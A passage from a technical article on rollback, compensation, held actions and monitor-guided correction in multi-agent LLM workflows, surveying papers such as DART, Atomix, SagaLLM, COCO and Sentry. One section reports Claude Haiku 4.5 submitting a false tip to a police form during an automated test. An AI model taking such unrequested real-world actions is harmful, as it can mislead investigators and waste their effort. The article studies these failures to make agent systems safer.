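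One of the two main ways to prevent this is for the harness to save all the agents and their shared files together, at a moment when no message is being sent. This is easy if only one agent acts at a time, because any pause between steps will do. However, a joint rollback also undoes the work of agents that had nothing to do with the error.

The harness can instead save each agent's state before every message it reads. If the Booker had a checkpoint just before event 5, it could return there with its question still pending, and the Searcher could answer again. This limits the rollback to steps that depended on the undone work, but the harness needs many more checkpoints and a record of what each agent read. Older systems often saved fewer checkpoints and rebuilt the states in between by replaying recorded messages. That assumes a program always responds to the same messages in the same way.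 A language model may not, so the harness would have to replay the model's recorded replies as well, as AgentRewind does for one agent.

### Which agent systems handle this

Most published rollback methods don't restore a whole multi-agent workflow. AgentRewind, GA-Rollback and RIR each restore one acting agent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and other stored state, describes rollback as the rarest capability. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes each agent's own state from a system-level state that includes task progress, shared results and records of failures. A checkpoint for a whole workflow would need to save both kinds of state.

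Rolling back too much is also a problem in practice. *ACRFence* (2026) collects reported problems from 12 agent frameworks and classifies four reports about the code editor Cursor as cases of its undo function reverting unrelated agents' work.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to handling the Searcher and the Booker, though its solution is mostly to refuse. It covers workflows with clearly defined stages. In its example, one stage reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the next picks a time and sends the invitations. The first stage then turns out to have used an outdated calendar. The harness can easily restore and rerun that stage, but the invitations might refer to a time that is no longer on the list.

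DART saves a checkpoint when a stage begins and another when the stage has completed a usable part of its work. After a failure, it identifies the stage that failed and looks for that stage's latest safe checkpoint. It rejects a checkpoint if a later stage has already used the output and committed to a result, or if rolling back would go past an action the developer has marked as irreversible. If no checkpoint is safe, DART reruns the whole task.

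Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks in which some work was already final. In these cases, runs that always returned to the start of the failed stage never succeeded. DART succeeded in all of them and typically repeated only one or two actions, compared with 16 to 29 for rerunning the whole task. They also compared DART with the built-in checkpoints of LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. Restoring from those checkpoints worked in three of the four settings but failed in the scheduling task after work had become final.

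Across 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 local rollbacks and blocked 12. An audit found no unsafe rollback among the 35, but a true unsafe rate as high as 8% could still produce this result by chance. People had defined the stages, their inputs and outputs, and the irreversible actions in advance. The failures were visible ones, such as timeouts and missing inputs, so DART would not react to the misread fare unless another monitor flagged it.

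Running the whole task again can be unsafe, though Yang and colleagues treat it as the safe choice. In the calendar example, a second run would send a second set of invitations unless something cancelled the first. DART also doesn't determine which other agents should be rolled back with the failed one. A fuller solution would trace which agents used the bad output, roll them back where possible, and stop for help where an action can't be undone.

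### Acting before the error spreads

The longer a harness waits, the more agents it may have to roll back and the more likely it is that one of them has done something irreversible. Wang, Pei and colleagues measured the value of acting early in their survey *Agent System Operations*. They built 32 tasks resembling ordinary online services, such as issuing a refund, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they changed one of the agent's decisions, for example by making it select the wrong order or skip the refund policy check. A run passed only if it ended with the right result and took no unsafe action.

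| Intervention | Right result | No unsafe action | Both | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 8.0 |
| Repair after the run has failed | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.1 |
| Repair as soon as a monitor detects the fault | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 12.5 |
| The same, with the faulty step identified | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 11.2 |

Late repair fixed nearly every result but couldn't remove any unsafe actions, because each change to an order left a permanent record. Intervening during the run reduced the number of runs with an unsafe action from 48 to 12. Identifying the faulty step shortened the repairs but rescued only two more runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

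The comparison involves one agent and tests the timing of a repair, not whether rollback works better than other kinds of repair. The monitor caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs, but monitors make far more mistakes on natural failures. Even with perfect detection, 12 runs contained an unsafe action because the agent had done something irreversible before the monitor's next check.

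## Actions that rollback cannot undo

Suppose a monitor catches the misread fare only after the Booker has paid. The harness can restore every agent's context and files to the point before the Searcher's message, but the airline still has the 420 euros. The restored Booker has no record of the payment, so it may buy a second ticket if it reaches the payment step again.

### Why a unique key may not prevent a second payment

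Payment services have a standard protection against accidental repeat charges. The program requesting a payment attaches a unique key, which the service stores. If the reply gets lost and the program resends the request with the same key, the service returns the result of the first payment instead of charging the card again.

When an ordinary program retries a payment, it resends the saved idempotency key, which lets the payment service recognize the duplicate. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before the payment has lost both the request and the key, so the model writes new ones. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't guarantee an identical request, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output. The harness could instead compute the key from the request's content, but Wang and colleagues point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that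 this key may not match the original if the rewritten request differs.

*ACRFence* reports a small test of this in which Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, sent money through a simulated bank that rejected repeated keys. The agent paid twice in all ten runs in which it was restored to a checkpoint from before the payment, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The test covers only one model and one kind of task, but any agent that makes up its own keys has the same weakness.

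The harness could prevent an exact repeat of a payment by creating the key itself and storing it where a rollback doesn't touch it. But a corrective rollback is often meant to lead to a different payment, perhaps 280 euros for a flight on another day. The harness therefore has to distinguish a repeat from a correction, because a corrected payment needs a new key.

None of the 12 agent frameworks in the *ACRFence* survey guarantees that an external action happens exactly once. Users of one framework, CrewAI, reported that it had sent emails twice, and users of another, n8n, reported that retries had caused repeated charges.

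### Compensation in reverse order

Database researchers faced a similar problem with transactions that take hours. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, hiding its unfinished changes from other users and discarding them if anything fails. With a long transaction, this can keep everybody else waiting. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the Saga, which splits the work into short steps $T_1$ to $T_n$. Each step becomes final as soon as it finishes, and each has a compensating action $C_i$. If step $j$ fails, the system carries out this sequence:

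$$T_1, \ldots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_1$$

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. They are new actions, so they don't recreate the original state. After a refund, the bank statement shows both the payment and the refund, and anyone who looked at the account in between saw the payment.

To treat the travel workflow as a Saga, suppose that the Booker also reserves a hotel, and that the harness compares the card charge with the traveller's limit only after the Writer has sent the itinerary. Looking up fares changes nothing outside the workflow and needs no compensation. The other steps do:

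| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| $T_1$: pay 420 euros for the flight | $C_1$: cancel the ticket and claim a refund | A cancellation fee, or the full cost of a non-refundable ticket |
| $T_2$: reserve the hotel | $C_2$: cancel the reservation | A cancellation fee |
| $T_3$: email the itinerary | $C_3$: email a correction | The first email, and anything the traveller did after reading it |

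The harness finds that the flight cost too much and runs $C_3$, $C_2$ and $C_1$. The Writer can correct the email but can't unsend it. Running these compensations in strict reverse order also sends the correction before the airline has agreed to a refund, so the correction could be wrong too if it promises one. It would be safer for the Writer to say only that the itinerary is no longer valid, then send a second message once the refund is certain. Better still, the harness could check the charge before the Writer sends anything. In general, irreversible steps should come as late as the task allows.

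### Sagas run by language models

Programmers normally write each compensation by hand. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system in which language models write and coordinate the compensations. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with flights, hotels and a train, for at most $5,000. After a person approves the itinerary, the system assigns one agent to make each booking and another to reverse it.

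A separate validation agent with access to the whole history checks each booking's inputs beforehand and its output afterwards for problems such as missing fields, nights without a hotel or a total above the budget. If a check fails, a coordinator agent uses a dependency graph to find the affected bookings and runs their compensating actions in reverse order. For example, cancelling the flight to Berlin also triggers a review of the hotel and the train. The system then replans the affected part.

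SagaLLM checks the output after making the booking, so only the input check can prevent a bad payment. Its coordinator records how to reverse the booking only after the output check passes. If the harness crashed between the booking and that record, a booking could exist with no recorded way to cancel it. Recording the cancellation plan before making the booking would prevent this.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four scheduling problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, without making any real bookings. In one problem, an accident at 1:00 pm triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan in which a driver, Pat, set off for the airport just after 1:00, although Pat had already been there and left with two passengers. SagaLLM guards against such mistakes by keeping a permanent log of completed actions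 outside the planning model's context.

According to Chang and Geng, only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also describe o1's plan as feasible. o1 tripled the 30 minutes left in Pat's drive at 1:00 to 90 minutes, and in its plan everyone reached the venue before the photographs at 3:00. Chang and Geng prescribe the same calculation for SagaLLM. They report no success rates, and the "compensations" in these problems are changes to a timetable. The experiments support keeping a permanent record of what has happened, but they provide no evidence that a model can write a cancellation procedure that works with a real airline.

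### Eight ways for a run and the outside world to disagree

A workflow can leave unwanted effects even if every tool does what the agent asked. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

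Trofimov and Novikov list eight such anomalies at the boundary between agent and tool, together with what would be needed to rule each one out:

| Anomaly | What happens | What the tool or service must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended payment goes through twice | A way to recognise a repeat of the same operation |
| Missing effect | The run finishes without an effect it relied on | A definite answer about whether the action happened; for linked actions, a way to complete all or none |
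| Orphaned compensation | The harness requests a refund without knowing whether the payment went through | A definite answer first, or a refund tool that checks for itself |
| Residue | An effect survives after the run aborts | A cancellation that works, or a way to delay the action |
| Premature effect | An action takes effect before the run has settled whether to keep it | A price quote, trial run or temporary hold |
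| Contaminated effect | The run keeps an action based on something it later withdraws, such as invitations naming a cancelled room | Stable identifiers for tracking dependencies, and a way to delay the final step |
| Conflicting effects | Two runs change the same thing, and the result depends on which goes first | Coordination of access to the shared item |
| Phantom compensation | The harness withdraws an action, but somebody else's reaction to it remains | Control over who can see the action, and when |

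**Missing effects** typically begin with a lost reply. Suppose the Booker sends the payment and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The harness can't tell whether the airline received the money. If it wrongly assumes that the payment worked, the Writer sends an itinerary and the traveller arrives at the airport without a ticket. Paying again risks a duplicate payment, and requesting a refund risks returning money that the airline never received. Abandoning the run without a refund could leave a paid ticket behind. Waiting avoids these mistakes, but the run never finishes.

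The airline can resolve this by letting the harness look up the payment's status, or by returning the original result when the harness repeats the request. In an ordinary distributed database, the participants run a recovery procedure after a lost reply, so the uncertainty is temporary. An outside tool may offer no such mechanism, and then better software on the agent's side can't resolve the uncertainty.

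**Effects that survive an aborted run** are a different problem, because the harness may have a full record of what happened and still be unable to reverse it. In the example of the 1,500-euro trip, the flight purchase is on record, but the airline won't take the ticket back. A successful response from a cancellation tool doesn't show that the purchase was undone, since the cancellation may return only part of the money. The tool therefore needs to specify what its cancellation reverses, or provide a way to avoid needing one. The agent could have used price quotes to add 900 and 700 and find that the total exceeded 1,500 before buying anything, or used temporary holds to reserve both and let one expire.

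Rollback cannot undo **what an outsider does in response to an action** before it is cancelled. Suppose a colleague receives the traveller's itinerary and buys a non-refundable ticket for the same flight. The harness then cancels the traveller's booking and gets a full refund, but the colleague still has a ticket. The workflow cannot undo that purchase because none of its agents made it. The only general protection is to control who can see an action before it is final. This is impossible for some tasks, such as negotiating a price, where an agent has to make an offer to find out how the seller will respond.

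### A false tip that went unnoticed for weeks

The longer an outside effect goes unnoticed, the more time other people have to act on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a single-agent case. In an automated test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen somebody who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

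The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had minimal real-world effects. In this case that was partly luck, because a detective could have spent a week on the tip, and withdrawing it would not have recovered that time.

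The test's instructions banned purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. A harness that holds every outgoing submission unless a developer has approved that kind would have stopped this one.

### Holding actions until the run passes its checks

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when each action may take effect. A developer first classifies the tools. If a tool's actions are reversible, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation, Atomix carries them out immediately and compensates for them if the run aborts. If they are irreversible, such as sending an email, it queues them and tells the agent that they are waiting.

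In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then writes a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and deletes the email. Otherwise, it sends the email once the list of actions is complete and all earlier work on the same bookings has finished.

Atomix does not check whether an action makes sense, but a developer can add a monitor or a fixed rule that does so just before release. For example, a rule could compare the checkout price with the traveller's limit, if the developer has classified payments as irreversible.

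Mohammadi and colleagues tested several methods on runs that failed or became invalid before they finished, and counted how many emails got out anyway:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool misclassified | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails in a parallel test, so Atomix did not stop invalid emails by blocking everything. Two other methods that held emails until confirmation also sent no invalid ones, which suggests that the waiting matters more than the rest of Atomix's design. The 500 trials cover five causes of failure, each repeated 100 times, and every count is a multiple of 100. Apparently each method either always or never leaked an email for a given cause, so the evidence is closer to five test cases than to 500.

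Holding actions back seems to help less when they can be undone. On simulated shop-assistant tasks with technical faults in 30% of tool calls, agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 of 30 for agents using checkpoint and replay.

Holding an action also keeps later steps from using its result. The Writer needs a ticket number, which doesn't exist until the Booker has paid, so the harness can't hold the payment until the whole workflow finishes. It has to check and release the payment first, then hold the email separately. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend dividing actions into small groups like this, each containing only those that must succeed or fail together.

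Even within a group, one irreversible action can succeed while another fails. If the harness releases a payment and the email after it fails permanently, the payment stands. Trofimov and Novikov argue that software on the agent's side can't prevent this. Both services would have to support a two-stage procedure, in which each guarantees that it can complete its part and then waits for the signal to do so. Email and most web services don't offer this.

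### Replaying a recorded result or opening a new branch

After a restore, the harness needs to know what the abandoned attempt did to the outside world. Wang and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that agent frameworks often don't record this. *ACRFence* proposes logging every irreversible tool call, with its arguments and the branch of the run that made it. When a restored agent makes an irreversible call, a small language model compares the call with the log. The model should ignore details that naturally change, like a reference number or the time, and focus on what the agent is trying to do, such as whom it is paying and how much.

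Suppose the first attempt paid 420 euros for flight F. There are two main possibilities after the restore:

| New request | Response |
|---|---|
| Pay 420 euros for flight F, with a new reference number | Return the recorded confirmation without contacting the airline |
| Pay 280 euros for flight G | Block the request, show the agent the earlier payment, and require it to open a new branch explicitly |

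Replaying the result works well after a crash, when the agent is trying to finish what it started. Correcting an error usually leads to the second case, because the restored agent is supposed to choose differently. The new branch makes the second payment deliberate and visible in the record but doesn't refund the first. The harness would still need a compensating action for flight F, preferably before paying for flight G.

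The log also can't replay a result that never arrived. If the connection dropped during the first payment, the log contains a request with no answer, and the harness again has to find out from the airline what happened. The model that compares requests could also mistake a genuine correction for a repeat, in which case the agent would receive a confirmation for the wrong flight. These risks are hard to assess because the researchers demonstrated the problem but didn't build the defence. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) develops the idea with a computer-checked specification of how a run should resume, tests of five frameworks against it, and a working repair.

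Researchers have also shown that rollback can itself be a security weakness, so a harness should control who can trigger it.

Both defences depend on accurate information about the tools. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools available in July 2026 through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The standard has four optional yes/no labels, including one for whether repeating a call is safe. About 26% of the tools carried none of these labels. Without one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools, the figure is 47%. None of the labels gives a harness a way to look up a payment's status or cancel it. Some tools may offer these functions anyway, but a developer has to check each one.

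## Reflection and local correction after an error is flagged

An agent that returns to a checkpoint with nothing new in its context may repeat its mistake. The harness can trigger reflection, in which the agent reasons about what went wrong before trying again, or a local correction, which rewrites only the flagged output. Either way, a language model has to fix a mistake that it or a similar model has just made.

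### Self-correction without outside help

Two well-known methods from 2023 have models criticise their own work. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, several times if necessary. In Reflexion, a model criticises a complete attempt at a task before making the next one. The original papers reported clear gains.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that much of the improvement came from help that a model wouldn't normally have. The Reflexion experiments used the known correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues tested up to two rounds of self-correction with and without this help:

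| Model and test | First answer | Stopping once the answer is right | Two rounds without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Telling a model when its answer is right, so that it stops revising, can greatly raise its score on multiple-choice questions. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that guessed among the four left after a wrong answer would find the right one within two guesses half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. When GPT-3.5 wasn't told whether its answers were right, it changed right mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

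Self-Refine's gains had a different cause. In one task, the model had to write sentences linking a given set of concepts, and the feedback prompt explained the requirements better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the clearer requirements in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

They also compared a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics and the vote scored 88.2%. A fair test of any correction method therefore has to compare it with using the same number of model calls for fresh attempts.

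### Newer models and reasoning models

Models sometimes fail to correct errors that they are able to recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The "blind spot" is the proportion of accuracy that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

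Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that size, a model that overcame 60 of 100 errors in a user's message would overcome only about 21 of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Typical training examples for ordinary chat models contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction, while the median examples in two large reasoning datasets contain 30 and 170.

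This seems to favour checks by a second agent, because the Searcher's error reaches the Booker as an incoming message. But planted errors exaggerate the benefit. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, then presented them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If a copy of the Searcher's model checked the Searcher's work, it would probably miss most of the Searcher's real mistakes too.

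Reasoning models cope better with planted errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model corrected some errors in its reasoning, but only the reasoning model R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. But much of the reflection in such models achieves little. *First Try Matters* (2025) analyses what eight reasoning models do after they reach a first candidate answer. In most cases, less than 2% of these reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These figures exclude mistakes the models fixed before reaching a first answer.

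*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which compares self-correction methods on reasoning and coding tasks, finds that asking a reasoning model to check its work again also helps little and takes a lot of time. One response is to ask for a revision only when it is likely to help. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) studies a learned gate that makes this decision before the model writes a second answer. A workflow monitor makes a similar decision, but it can also read the tool results. Instead of asking "Are you sure?", which gives the Searcher no new information, it can point to something specific to check, such as a fare that doesn't match the airline's result.

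### COCO's parallel monitor

COCO, the system from Liang and colleagues, gives the agent a diagnosis of its error. A developer first chooses which steps to monitor. When an agent finishes one of these steps, the workflow continues while a separate language model checks the output for faulty logic, the wrong format or missing content. This monitor turns its assessment into a confidence score. If the score crosses a threshold, the monitor reports the type of error, the reasons for its judgement and the relevant part of the trace.

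The harness then returns to a snapshot of the flagged step, which holds the agent's input, earlier prompts and reasoning. It adds the diagnosis and the failed output to the prompt, and varies the prompt to steer the model away from its earlier reasoning. The agent assesses whether the criticism is valid, which is meant to keep it and the monitor from alternating between conflicting fixes. It then writes a new output, and the later steps run again from there. If the monitor rejects the new output too, the exchange can repeat until it accepts one. The monitor can also come from a different model family, so that the two are less likely to miss the same errors.

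In the travel workflow, the Searcher would see the airline's figure of 420 again, along with its own message giving 240 and a report that the two don't match.

Liang and colleagues tested COCO on difficult arithmetic (GSM-Hard), general knowledge, short programs (MBPP) and sentence writing. The agents and monitors used small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. These are the scores on two of the tests and the average over all four:

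| Agents | Monitor | GSM-Hard | MBPP | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen model | None | 68.08 | 66.00 | 68.52 |
| Qwen workflow | None | 63.99 | 65.00 | 69.86 |
| Qwen workflow | Llama | 69.89 | 74.40 | 74.37 |
| Qwen workflow | Qwen | 68.75 | 76.60 | 74.18 |
| Llama workflow | None | 56.48 | 55.80 | 58.09 |
| Llama workflow | Qwen | 60.23 | 60.40 | 63.59 |
| Llama workflow | Llama | 52.01 | 55.40 | 58.46 |

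The paper's headline improvement of 6.5% is the relative gain for one pairing, Qwen agents with a Llama monitor. Their average rose 4.5 points, from 69.86 to 74.37. Across the four pairings, the relative gain ranged from 0.63% to 9.5%.

On GSM-Hard, much of the gain from COCO made up for a loss that the workflow itself had caused. A single Qwen model scored 68.08, the workflow without COCO 63.99, and the workflow with COCO 69.89. The corrected workflow therefore beat the single model by less than two points on GSM-Hard, compared with more than eight points on MBPP.

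The evidence for mixing model families is also weaker than it first appears. Llama agents did much better with a Qwen monitor than with a Llama monitor, which made them worse on GSM-Hard and MBPP. But Qwen is the stronger model, so it may just be the better critic. Qwen agents did almost equally well with either monitor. This gives diversity some support, because without a benefit from mixing families, the weaker Llama model might have been the worse monitor.

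### What the reflection adds to COCO

Liang and colleagues also switched off the agent's reflection and the monitor's step-by-step reasoning, separately and together. These averages cover only GSM-Hard and MBPP:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Neither | 69.00 |
| Reflection only | 68.30 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 71.50 |
| Both | 72.15 |

Reflection alone lowered the score slightly. The researchers attribute this to the failed output staying in the prompt, where it confuses the model when it has no structured reasoning to work with. Even alongside step-by-step reasoning, reflection added only 0.65 points, compared with 2.5 from better reasoning by the monitor. With neither, COCO still scored about 4.5 points above the uncorrected workflow on these two tests, so most of its gain came from simpler parts of the system.

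Some of that may have been luck, since the researchers didn't report a comparison in which the agent retried from the same snapshot without a diagnosis. They also give a proof that repeated rounds of reflection would eventually produce an output that the monitor accepts. But the proof assumes that every critique makes an acceptable output more likely, and a monitor can accept a wrong answer.

Running the monitor in parallel saves time. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen workflow took an average of 15.0 seconds with a Llama monitor and 22.7 seconds with a Qwen monitor. Without COCO it took 15.6 seconds, but that version included an extra analysis step, which the researchers had added to make the computing effort comparable.

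The drawback is that later agents may work on a bad output before the monitor finishes. COCO restarts from the faulty step while the original workflow continues, so some of that work is wasted. In these tests, this wasted only computing time because the agents were producing text. But in the travel workflow, the Booker could pay before the monitor reported the wrong fare. A safer harness would let harmless steps continue but make the Booker wait for the monitor to finish.

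### MASC's correction before the handoff

When MASC, the detector of unusual steps from Shen and colleagues, flags an output, the next agent waits while a correction agent, separate from the one that made the mistake, rewrites it. The correction agent reads the earlier history, the flagged output and an instruction to reconsider it. Its new version replaces the original in the shared history, so later agents never see the mistake. This suits errors that exist only in a message. If the Searcher had also damaged a file, rewriting its message would not repair the file.

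Shen and colleagues added MASC to four multi-agent layouts running on GPT-4o-mini and tested them on six sets of questions. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations, but only by 0.51 to 3.15 points. The paper reports an average gain of 1.29 points, although the individual gains in its results average 1.39.

The size of the gain isn't surprising, because MASC gives the correction agent only an anomaly score, which doesn't explain what is wrong with the output. The agent gets little more than a request to look again, so the results depend on flagging the right outputs. On school mathematics, MASC raised average accuracy from 87.10% to 89.56%. Accuracy fell to 86.24% when a language-model judge that reviewed each step replaced MASC's detector. On Who&When, that judge had ranked wrong steps no better than chance when it didn't have the reference answers, so using it here is close to rewriting messages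 at random.

### How much to tell the agent

Dubey ran the comparison that COCO's evaluation lacks. In 55 wrong runs that the fixed checks had flagged, the harness rolled back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there with one of several prompts. Dubey repeated every condition three times and judged success against the correct answers, which the prompts didn't use.

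| What the agent received after rollback | Runs recovered | p-value against a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fresh attempt) | 16% | – |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% | 0.0005 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 0.0347 |
| The check's finding, with values | 36% | 0.0192 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |
| An adaptive choice of prompt | 21% | 0.61 |

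The 16% result for a fresh attempt shows how much a retry can achieve by luck. Dubey compared five prompts with this control, so a standard correction for multiple tests lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. Only the prompt that names the failed check meets this threshold. The two 36% results are promising but could be due to chance.

Supplying the values helped less than one might expect. They included the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs, yet only about 20 runs recovered, so at least six failed even though the prompt contained the right answer. In the other 29 runs, the values may have misled the agent, because the check's total is wrong if the agent skipped a price lookup. Naming the check avoids this problem because the agent has to work out the answer again. But the gap between 45% and 36% is only about five runs, and Dubey didn't test the two prompts against each other,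 so this isn't evidence that supplying values does harm.

Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It fixed 25 runs and broke none, because the checks hadn't flagged any correct run. Repairs added an average of about one model call per run. These appear to be the same low-randomness runs that Dubey inspected when writing the checks, so the improvement might be smaller on new tasks.

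Retrying doesn't fix some failures. In 25 further live runs, Dubey planted five kinds of failure, and retries fixed only one kind, an agent that had drifted from its goal (four of five runs). If a tool is broken, a retry gets the same broken result, so it is more useful to stop early and ask for help. A circuit breaker ended looping runs after ten steps instead of 30.

For the travel workflow, the main result suggests a short message: the fare check has failed, so read the airline's result again.

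### Storing advice that has worked

A harness could also learn how to fix the kinds of failure that recur. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this without keeping all its advice in the agent's context. At each step, Sentry first tests whether the environment can carry out the proposed action. If the action is invalid, for example because it names a button that doesn't exist, Sentry shows the agent the required format and asks for a replacement.

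If the action is valid, a language model reads it together with the last five rounds of reasoning, action and result. It looks for stalled progress, such as repeated searches, and for reasoning that the observations don't support. When it finds a problem, it labels the failure and retrieves up to five lessons about similar failures. A lesson might advise broadening a search after several empty results. Sentry adds these lessons and the evidence to a prompt for the agent's next step, but doesn't roll anything back.

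Sentry then monitors the next ten rounds. If the agent has stopped the faulty behaviour and is making progress again, Sentry stores what worked as a new lesson. A language model judges whether the agent has recovered, because Sentry has no access to the benchmark's scores. Human annotators agreed with 81.8% of these verdicts in a sample of 99.

Ji and colleagues compared Sentry with four other methods that intervene during a run, using Qwen3.5-9B for the agent:

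| Benchmark | Agent alone | Best other method | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average reward | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld, checks passed | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite, issues resolved | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay, steps completed | 42.0% | 68.7% | 73.6% |

The result on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, is by far the strongest. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real coding problems, the gain over the agent alone is about five of 50 tasks. Recovery is easier in Mind2Web Replay than on a real website, because the agent is told when an action is wrong and stays on the same page. The other methods also ran on the small Qwen model, which may have put AgentForesight at a disadvantage because it normally uses a specially trained auditor.

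A paired experiment by Ji and colleagues gives a better measure of the advice's effect. They copied 200 runs just as Sentry was about to give advice about stalled or unsupported reasoning. One copy of each run received the advice and the other did not, and neither got any further help. With advice, 60.5% recovered from the immediate problem, compared with 33.5% without. The final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

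The tests also support storing only advice that has worked. When Sentry saved lessons without checking whether the agent had recovered, the WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.343. With no stored lessons, it was 0.295. In a separate test, lessons carried over to new tasks, with a fixed collection learned from 50 tasks raising the reward on 50 others from 0.251 to 0.364.

Keeping the same collection permanently in the agent's context lowered that 0.364 to 0.296, even though Sentry could still retrieve the relevant lessons when needed. Advice that helps a stuck agent can evidently distract one that is doing well. In one WebShop run with another method, an agent that always had its recovery rules in context found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

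Sentry has the same model act, detect failures and judge recovery, so the same blind spots may affect all three roles. The agents also worked alone. In a multi-agent workflow, several handoffs could occur during the ten rounds that Sentry waits before judging a recovery, and its advice can't retract a message that another agent has already read.

### Guidance that lasts through a second attempt

An agent can stop acting on even an accurate diagnosis as the run goes on. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, measured this in 173 repeat attempts at customer-service tasks, each beginning with a diagnosis of the previous failure. By the fifth tool call, only 71% of the attempts had followed every instruction in the diagnosis, and by the thirteenth, fewer than half had.

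AgentTether starts its repair after a run has failed. It divides the trace into units, each recording what the agent saw, thought and did, and what happened next. A graph links consecutive units and units that share something, such as an identifier or an error message. Two detectors look for unusual parts of the graph. One learned what normal runs look like from 21,143 successful runs on other tasks, and the other compares each unit with the rest of the same run.

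A separate language model reads the suspicious parts and identifies the cause. AgentTether turns this diagnosis into short instructions for the next attempt. Like Dubey's best prompt, the instructions describe the kind of mistake without giving exact values. A memory records which problems the agent has fixed and which remain, so that a third attempt doesn't undo the progress of the second.

During the new attempt, a monitor checks for repeated calls, departures from the goal and corrections that the agent still hasn't made. The monitor can add a reminder to a tool result or, if the agent is about to stop too soon, send the agent a new message. Limits on how often the monitor may intervene are meant to keep it from taking over the run.

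In the paper's opening example, a customer wants to deposit a $25 cheque and then close an account. The agent leaves the amount out of the deposit call, so the deposit fails and the account can't be closed. When the agent reflects, it wrongly attributes the failure to the account information and repeats the faulty call. A useful diagnosis has to identify the missing amount, and the agent has to remember that diagnosis when it reaches the deposit again.

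Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 123 tasks that Qwen3.7-max had failed. Every method could make up to three more attempts:

| Method | Tasks repaired, of 123 | Banking tasks repaired, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 53 | 22 |
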